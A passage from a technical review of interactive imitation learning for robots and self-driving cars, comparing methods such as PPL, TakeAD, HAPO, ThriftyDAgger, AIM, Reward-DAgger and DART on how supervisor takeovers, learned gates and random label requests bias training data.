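PPL also did better on two simulated robot tasks with simulated supervisors. In table wiping, it reached 80% success with about 200 steps of supervisor control, while Peng and colleagues' method reached 58% with 2,300. In fitting a metal ring over a peg, PPL reached 51% and the other method 35%, with almost the same amount of control. The supervisor succeeded only 60% of the time on that task.

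Cai and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test PPL on a physical robot or car. They also assume that the supervisor always knows and demonstrates the best correction. In *Q-OIL*, people often failed to improve on the robot's own action. Given such a correction, PPL would attach a wrong preference to the current state and to several predicted ones.

### Which parts of PPL matter?

Cai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method in MetaDrive, using a simulated supervisor and 10,000 steps of training.

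| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Simple steering equations instead of the simulator | 78% |
| Cloning loss only | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |
| Cloning the preferred actions instead of ranking them | 36% |
| Random action as the preferred half of each pair | 45% |
| Random action as the rejected half | 38% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the preference loss | 80% |
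| IPO as the preference loss | 35% |
| SLiC-HF as the preference loss | 32% |

Neither half of the loss works well alone. The preference loss fails by itself, which is consistent with the problem with ratios described above, where the learner can avoid the rejected actions without learning to drive.

Cloning the preferred actions at predicted states did six points worse than not using those states at all. We would expect this if the borrowed actions are often better than the learner's but still not right. The difference is small, though, and could be chance.

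The results in the last three rows are more surprising. DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF are methods for training on preferences, developed mainly for language models. DPO matched PPL's own loss, though it needed a reference policy trained on 10,000 demonstrated steps. IPO and SLiC-HF did worse than the cloning loss alone. Whether predicted pairs help therefore depends on the loss used to train on them, and a researcher who had tried IPO first might have concluded that they don't help.

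The list does not include a version that uses pairs only at the current state, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from ranking actions and how much from extending the ranking to predicted states.

#### The best horizon

The experiments that varied the horizon, L, come closer to answering this question. In MetaDrive, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell at larger values. With horizons of 3, 4 or 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than Peng and colleagues' method did after 15,000.

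This pattern matches the theory's prediction and is the best evidence that the predicted states contribute something. But the best horizon is only four steps, or 0.4 seconds, much less than the full second that the supervisor sees. The ring task used L = 6, so each new task probably needs its own search for a good horizon.

The appropriate horizon may also vary with risk within one task. The same correction could stay right for seconds on a straight, empty road but might be wrong after two steps in a tight bend.

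#### Errors in the prediction

To test PPL with a poor prediction model, Cai and colleagues added random noise to the predicted states. PPL still outperformed the other methods with noise up to 25% of the state vector's size in driving and table wiping, and up to 12.5% in the ring task.

Random noise is a fairly mild test, because its errors point in all directions and partly cancel out over many pairs. A model that treats other cars as stationary makes systematic errors. For example, it predicts collisions too early when the car in front is driving in the same direction. The steering equations did almost as well as the simulator in MetaDrive, which suggests that such errors mattered little over 0.4 seconds. They would matter more over a longer horizon, or where the simulator's traffic is unlike real traffic.

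### Preference pairs from driving takeovers

*Post-training* means further training of a policy that already works reasonably well. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the construction of preference pairs as the central design choice, since the pairs are both the data and the supervision. Other researchers have constructed these pairs differently from PPL.

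*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a program as the supervisor in CARLA, another driving simulator. The program has access to the exact position of every road user and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the learner's. In each pair, the preferred action is the program's action in a recorded takeover state, and the rejected action is the one the learner currently ranks highest in that state.

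TakeAD rejects the learner's current first choice whenever it differs from the program's, so the rejected half of the pair changes as the learner improves. In PPL, the rejected action stays in the dataset even after the learner has stopped proposing it. TakeAD avoids this waste because a pair stops contributing to the loss once the learner's first choice matches the program's. But it also rejects first choices that would have been just as safe as the program's.

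Each round of training began with cloning and then used preferences. Over four rounds, the learner's success rate on 220 test routes rose from 25% to 41%, and its driving score, which combines progress with rule-following, rose from 61.8 to 71.4. A fifth round brought no improvement.

In a separate comparison, cloning alone led to 30% success, preferences alone to 33%, and both together to 35%. The first two differ by only about seven routes, but preferences alone clearly did not cause the collapse seen in PPL. This is probably because the learner had already learned to drive from demonstrations, whereas PPL starts from scratch.

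In *CoReVLA* (2025), people supervised the learner in a driving simulator and took over from it. After training on preferences from these takeovers, the policy had a driving score of 72.2 and a success rate of 50% on the same benchmark. The two projects began with different policies, so their results can't show whether people or programs supply better preference pairs.

#### The moments before the takeover

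All three of these driving methods leave out the approach to the danger. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) argues that because they supervise the learner only from the takeover onwards, it learns to drive with small safety margins. In the lane example, PPL creates pairs at offsets 2, 3 and 4 but none at offset 1, where a different action would have avoided the takeover.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses those earlier moments using 11,162 takeovers from real roads in three Chinese cities. Its method moves the driver's correction back in time. If a driver swerves around a street cleaner at second 10, the method creates alternative paths in which the same swerve begins at 9.5 seconds, 9 seconds and so on, each starting from where the car was at that time.

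Ren and colleagues reverse PPL's assumption by applying a correction to an earlier state that did occur, rather than to a later one that never did. Both methods can apply a correction where it doesn't fit. In two of the four scenes that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some of the shifted paths leave the drivable area.

They deal with this by adding other candidates and choosing among them. The candidates include the existing policy's own plans and random variations of those plans. A neural network scores every candidate, having learned from two kinds of evidence:

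- It learns to give high scores to paths close to what the car or driver really did. This counts only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover.
- In those six seconds, it also learns to score the recorded path lower than the alternatives are scored on average.

The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only if it scores clearly higher. A bad correction can therefore be replaced by a better candidate, whereas PPL stores every predicted pair without checking it.

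In test scenes reconstructed from real recordings, this raised the policy's success rate from 70.9% to 81.6%. Simply imitating the recorded driving raised it to 75.3%. This study's data are the most realistic here, although the tests took place in reconstructions, where mistakes cause no harm.

The method assumes that something was wrong before every takeover. About 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, and drivers sometimes step in when they don't need to. The existing policy's plans stay among the candidates partly for this reason, but the scorer still learns to give a lower score to the path recorded before an unnecessary takeover.

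### Preferences without matched pairs

A robot that has knocked over a cup can't go back and try another action. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for not comparing actions in pairs. Its method, HAPO, instead labels each recorded action as desirable or undesirable. It labels the ten actions before a takeover as undesirable and all others, including demonstrations and corrections, as desirable.

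Training then maximises

$$v(s,a) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z) & \text{if } a \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z - r) & \text{if } a \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad r = \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

where π_0 is the policy before this round of training and z measures how far the new policy has moved from it overall. If z is zero and the policy has halved the probability of an undesirable action, σ(z − r) rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The weights λ_D and λ_U focus training on desirable actions that the robot gets badly wrong and on undesirable ones that it still comes close to repeating.

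HAPO doesn't need a prediction model, and it covers the steps leading up to the takeover. But it gives no information about the states the takeover prevented, and its fixed window of ten actions, like the 15-step window in Sirius, fits only supervisors with a certain reaction time.

On four simulated tasks, HAPO raised the average success rate of a pretrained vision-language-action model from 40.5% to 48%. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks. Cloning the demonstrations and takeovers together gave 39%. The lowest result, 37%, came from training on artificial pairs, whose rejected actions were the model's own predictions with random noise added.

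That last result agrees with PPL's ablations, in which random rejected actions cut success from 81% to 38%. A rejected action seems to help only if the learner would really make that mistake. PPL's predicted states are invented, but it avoids this problem, possibly because the mistakes attached to them are the learner's own.

Xia and colleagues also had a real robot fit a square block over a peg, with 20 trials in each of four conditions. One was the original condition, and the other three changed the peg's position, the background and the peg's colour, respectively. Success rose from 65% to 85% in the original condition, a difference of only four trials. But across all four conditions it rose from 25 to 45 trials out of 80, which is much less likely to be chance.

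Matched pairs are possible on real robots if the robot never has to carry out the rejected actions. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) takes the state where a correction began and has the robot's policy generate the actions it would have taken from there. These are the rejected half of the pair, and the person's actions are the preferred half. The original policy stays unchanged, and the learned preferences steer its actions as the robot works.

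On four real insertion tasks, this method succeeded 90.5% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the unguided policy and 84.5% for cloning the corrections. Learning from preferences beat cloning by six points, far less than the 39-point gap in PPL's ablations. The tasks and starting policies differ too much for us to tell why, but a robot that already succeeds most of the time has less room to improve.

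*PreferenceFlow* also has a horizon problem. The person reacts to what happens during the correction, while the robot's alternative depends only on the first camera view. Longer stretches make the comparison less fair and may make the preference noisier.

One way to handle such noise is to vary how much a preference counts. *OHP-RL* (2026) learns from both a task reward and takeovers, and adjusts how much the takeover preferences count in each state. On three real manipulation tasks, its preference guidance worked better than imitation when the corrections were coarse. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) instead trains a value function on preferences between behaviour before and after a correction. A value function might make it possible to check each of PPL's predicted pairs before storing it, and to end the horizon where the supervisor's action is no longer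 better.

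## Would a different rule for switching control remove the bias?

PPL needs predicted states only because the supervisor's timing kept the real ones out of the data. Researchers can instead collect the data differently. If the learner itself requests help, a written rule replaces the supervisor's unknown threshold. Researchers can also leave some decisions to chance by requesting labels at random moments or pushing the supervisor off course during demonstrations.

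### Asking for help on a budget

HG-DAgger requires somebody to watch the learner all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot decide when to call a person instead. It asks for help if either of two numbers is too high:

- *Novelty* is the disagreement between several policies trained on different samples of the supervisor's data, much like the doubt in HG-DAgger.
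- *Risk* is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the learner's chance of reaching the goal after taking action a in state s. A distant success counts for less than a near one.

The person chooses a budget, α, the share of steps at which they are willing to be called. The system then sets each threshold so that a share α of the states the learner has visited lies above it. The person keeps control until the learner's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk is below its median for the visited states.

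This budget acts as a threshold. In the lane example, with a perfect risk estimate, a budget of one call every seven steps corresponds to a takeover at offset 2, and one call every 31 steps corresponds to a takeover at offset 4. How much danger the record contains then depends on how busy the person is.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to put a ring over a peg, with a budget of 1%. Either novelty or risk can trigger a call, so calls came at about 1.9% of steps. The trained robot succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. When either novelty or risk was removed, it succeeded in 49. However, the person took 43.6 actions per successful training episode, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger, so some of the gain may come from having more labels. On a real cable-routing task, where the amounts of human control were similar, the method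 succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10.

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where C is the number of takeovers per episode, I is the number of actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching, counted in steps. On the peg task, this comes to about 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less work only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps.

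But the formula leaves out the effort of watching. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game whenever no robot needed help, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session. With HG-DAgger, the robots averaged 5.1, even though participants watched constantly and had no game to play.

### Learning the gate from takeovers

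Cai, Peng and Zhou, who also developed PPL, doubt that disagreement between policies is a good guide to when people would step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated drives. In one, the car in front turns suddenly and the supervisor steps in, but the disagreement stays below the threshold. In the other, the disagreement triggers a request on a bend that the supervisor thinks the learner can handle. The paper calls this supervisor human but also states that it includes no experiments with real people, so the examples are weak evidence about human behaviour.

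Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns a gate from takeovers:

1. The supervisor watches the first two drives and takes over when necessary.
2. AIM trains a score, Q_I(s, a), on the states where takeovers happened. The target is −1 for the supervisor's action. It is +1 for the learner's current action if the two differ by more than a set amount.
3. A second loss passes high scores back to the steps that led to those states, so the learner can ask for help before it gets into trouble.
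4. From then on, the learner asks for help when its action scores higher than 95% of the actions it would take in states from its own driving. The supervisor keeps control until the two actions are close again.

The first loss, for step 2, is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_I(s,a_S)+1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(a_L,a_S)\,(Q_I(s,a_L)-1)^2\big]$$

where a_S and a_L are the supervisor's and learner's actions, and f is 1 if they differ by more than the set amount and 0 otherwise. Once the learner acts like the supervisor in a state, f becomes 0 and nothing pushes the score up any more.

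In MetaDrive, each method had a budget of 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention. AIM reached 82% success, HG-DAgger 61% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. Without the second loss, AIM reached 57%. The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on whether time spent watching counts as attention. It counted toward HG-DAgger's budget, so HG-DAgger collected about 900 labels, while AIM collected about 1,900. ThriftyDAgger had 2,000 labels, so the number of labels can't explain AIM's lead over it.

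AIM's learner also drove for about 5,800 steps by itself, mostly with nobody watching. That does no harm in a simulator, but on a road nobody would be ready to correct a mistake that the gate failed to detect.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network. In the first two drives, it took over whenever its action differed enough from the learner's, the same comparison AIM uses for its labels. AIM therefore had to learn the kind of rule it already assumed. People may be harder to imitate, since those in *Q-OIL* seemed to respond more to recent progress than to single actions.

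A learned gate can also miss hazards that the supervisor misses. If the supervisor overlooks ice in the first two drives, AIM has no takeover on ice to learn from. Unless ice resembles something that did prompt a takeover, the gate won't trigger a request for help there later, so the learner won't receive the label that could correct the gate.

### Watching for progress

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, base their gate on progress. A pretrained model looks at the camera images, reads the task instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate then measures the rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. It calls a person when

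$$\big(\rho_{75} < -0.9 \ \text{ and } \ \Delta \ge 0.05\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \rho_{225} < 0$$

where ρ₇₅ and ρ₂₂₅ are the correlations over the last 75 and 225 steps, and Δ is the drop from the highest progress in the last 75 steps. The first condition catches sudden setbacks, such as a dropped object. The second catches a robot that is stuck, perhaps because it keeps missing its grasp. If progress falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.50 over 75 steps, the gate calls a person. If it falls only to 0.57, the correlation is still −1 but the drop is too small for the first condition. After a call, the person controls the robot until the episode ends.

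The gate doesn't depend on the policy, so Li and colleagues could keep the same settings across tasks and as the policy changed. They used these settings on four real tasks, three of which resembled examples in the progress model's training data. After two rounds of corrections, average success had risen from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for Diff-DAgger, a gate based on the policy's uncertainty. Each average comes from 80 trials, so the nine-point lead over Diff-DAgger could be due to chance.

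Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reacts only after something has gone wrong, and that a stuck robot may continue for several seconds before it calls for help. They consider this a limitation where risks are high or failures are hard to recover from. The late reaction also means that the data will contain many dropped objects and missed grasps but few examples of how to prevent them. Errors that look like progress on camera may not trigger a call at all.

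### Why a known gate is still biased

Each of the three gates selects states differently. A gate based on disagreement fails when all the policies confidently make the same mistake. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) created such a case by changing where a simulated expert wanted a robot to put a cup. The policies had all learned the old location, so they were likely to agree. With a gate that combined disagreement and a safety classifier, the expert had control about 30% of the time in the first episode after the change. With their method, ConformalDAgger, which adjusts its uncertainty after each correction, the expert's share rose from about 20% to 60%. When the expert's goal stayed the same, the two gates behaved similarly.

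With a written gate, researchers no longer have to guess G(s), the probability of a takeover in each state. But if the gate uses a fixed threshold, this probability is always 0 or 1. States below the threshold never receive a label, so the data still fail the overlap condition for reweighting.

A machine-run gate also changes what we can infer from the autonomous data. When nobody takes over, the supervisor may have been playing a memory game instead of watching, so their inaction isn't evidence that they approved.

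### Asking at random moments

Random requests can provide the missing labels. When Zhao and colleagues trained a real robot arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard, the interface prompted the person to take control with a 20% probability at any moment. The robot also asked for help when it was uncertain. Their method, ConformalDAgger, uses the corrections to update its estimate of uncertainty and divides each update by the probability of receiving a correction. A correction with a 20% chance therefore counts five times as much, because it also represents four similar moments without one.

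The same idea could correct training data. Let z be 1 if a step receives a label and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the known probability of a label. If ℓ is the learner's error at that step, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z}{p}\,\ell\right] = \ell$$

Suppose the supervisor in the lane example takes over at offset 2. In 700 steps, the car spends about 400 at offset 0, 200 at offset 1 and 100 at offset 2. Takeovers label only the 100 steps at offset 2. If the system also requests labels at random for 10% of the other steps, it gets about 40 at offset 0 and 20 at offset 1. Giving each of these requested labels a weight of 10 restores the proportions of 400, 200 and 100.

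This works even when the data don't record the reason for a takeover. In the braking example, the correct force averaged 2.8, but the takeover data averaged about 4.8 because the supervisor stepped in more often on wet roads. Out of 100 steps, 18 of the 26 takeovers are on wet roads, compared with only two of the other 74 steps. If the system requests labels for a random tenth of those 74 steps and adds them to the takeover data with a weight of 10 each, the expected average returns to 2.8. The correction doesn't require detecting wet roads or estimating the supervisor's threshold, because the system sets the probability of each random request.

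Random requests still can't label states that never occur, so the system would have to delay some takeovers to reach offsets 3 and 4. Suppose it picks one in ten arrivals at offset 2 at random, and the supervisor then waits until offset 4 if the car keeps drifting. In 1,000 steps, the car reaches offset 3 about seven times and offset 4 three or four times. Giving these visits a weight of 10 recovers the learner's own distribution on average, although estimates from so few visits will be noisy. At offset 4, the car is also one step from a crash. That risk may be acceptable for a robot folding shirts, but it would be hard to justify for a car with people around it.

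Random requests also use human effort on easy states. In the 700-step example, two-thirds of the random labels are at offset 0. When people label by taking control, only the first state of each takeover is chosen at random, because their own actions lead to the rest. In Zhao and colleagues' robot experiment, each request put the person in control for 16 steps. Asking for a label without handing over control would avoid this problem but, as with DAgger, people tend to label badly when they aren't in control.

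*UniIntervene++* instead periodically tests the learner without its two automated helpers, which could otherwise hide what the learner can now do. The rest of the time, a learned scheduler chooses between the learner and the helpers. The test periods get longer after repeated successes and shorter after safety failures. Across five real tasks, people had control for only 0.77% of training steps, but people and helpers together had control for 56%. The researchers did not test the scheduler without the test periods, so the effect of these periods is unknown. A person can still interrupt when the robot gets into danger, so some states remain out of reach.

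### Disturbing the demonstrations

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) exposes the supervisor to mistakes like the learner's by adding random noise to the controls during demonstrations. The supervisor has to recover, and the learner copies the supervisor's intended actions, without the noise.

The noise should resemble the learner's errors. DART first trains a policy on some demonstrations, then measures how its actions differ from the supervisor's. With T steps per demonstration, the covariance of the noise is

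$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\pi_L(s_t)-\pi_S(s_t)\big)\big(\pi_L(s_t)-\pi_S(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}$$

so the noise is strongest in the directions where the learner is least accurate. The system then scales it to the size of error expected from the final policy. If the learner's steering typically differs from the supervisor's by 3 degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 degrees before scaling. Tripling the variance would raise that to about 5 degrees.

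In the lane example, the learner drifts outward half the time, whereas the supervisor would return to the centre. DART would therefore push the car outward at half of all steps during the demonstration. The car would then visit every offset exactly as often as when the learner drives alone, and the supervisor's intended action would be recorded each time. But the car would also crash just as often. Weaker disturbances would be safer, but dangerous states would become rare. With a push at one step in ten, the car would reach offset 3 or beyond only about once in 1,000 steps.

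On a simulated humanoid robot, DART matched DAgger's performance with only small disturbances. The disturbed demonstrations earned only 5% less reward than the supervisor normally did, while some of the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less. Four people also trained a real robot to clear a path to a bottle in a cupboard. The average success rate was 79% with DART and 49% with ordinary demonstrations. With twice the noise variance it was 72%, and Laskey and colleagues suggest that this may have been too much noise for people to handle.

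They also prove that Gaussian noise gives every action a non-zero probability, so a theoretical bound on distribution shift is finite. But the proof assumes that the noise doesn't affect how the supervisor acts. A non-zero probability can also be too small to produce any examples, especially if the learner repeats a mistake many times in a row and the noise is independent at each step.

Researchers disagree about whether the noise needs such careful design. Laskey and colleagues found that equal noise in all directions worked badly and led to unsafe policies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* reports that simple noise worked reliably, while DART's shaping of the noise could be too aggressive on a humanoid task. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. The newer paper also proves that if the expert can recover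 from small disturbances, simple noise can prevent errors from growing exponentially without repeated corrections from the expert. In that case, demonstrations with added noise might replace many takeovers.

### Letting errors play out in simulation

Li and colleagues tested their gate in a simulator, where the supervisor can let the learner fail. They ran a policy 200 times on each of four tasks with nobody stepping in, then applied the gate to 150 of the recordings per task and checked whether it would have called for help in the runs that failed. Live takeovers can't provide this check, because they prevent the failure that would show whether help was necessary.

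The gate's best *balanced accuracy* was at least 96% on every task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs in which the gate called for help and the share of successful runs in which it didn't. The gate was more accurate than the five others, but slow. To reach 95% balanced accuracy, it took on average 30–45% of the allowed time to call for help in runs that failed.

A simulator can also save the state at a takeover and continue from it twice, once with the supervisor in control and once with the learner. The learner's run shows whether the takeover was a false alarm, and it reaches states that the takeover would have prevented. The supervisor can then demonstrate recoveries from those states, much as *DreamVLA* collects recoveries from failed runs. This puts nobody in danger, but the supervisor still has to provide the labels, and they help only if the simulated states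 resemble real ones. Some states also have no good label because nobody could recover from them. Li and colleagues trained and compared policies on simulated tasks where their expert, itself a trained policy, could consistently recover from common failures, so their results don't cover such states.

### What to log

These corrections depend on information that many takeover records leave out. A useful log would contain the following for every step:

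| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The learner's proposed action, including during takeovers | Shows what the supervisor prevented and allows a simulator to continue the error |
| The supervisor's intended action and the action carried out | Keeps added noise out of the training labels |
| Who had control | Separates takeovers, autonomous driving and automated help |
| What triggered the switch, with the gate's score and threshold | Distinguishes a person's decision from a machine's request or a random check |
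| The probability of a random request | Provides the weight for the label |
| The outcome, including what happened after the learner regained control | Helps to separate the learner's successes from the supervisor's rescues |

The log has to include the threshold because ThriftyDAgger and AIM recalculate theirs during training. Without the old values, researchers can't later work out which states would have triggered a request. Logging the probability of a random request is just as important, because an estimate made afterwards could be wrong in the same way as a guess about a person's threshold.

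Recording outcomes takes the most work because a person or a reliable detector has to determine whether the task succeeded. Most of the other information is easy to store. Gao and colleagues point out that a missed grasp alone doesn't show what caused it, which could be an outdated estimate of the object's position, an unsuitable grip or a late movement.
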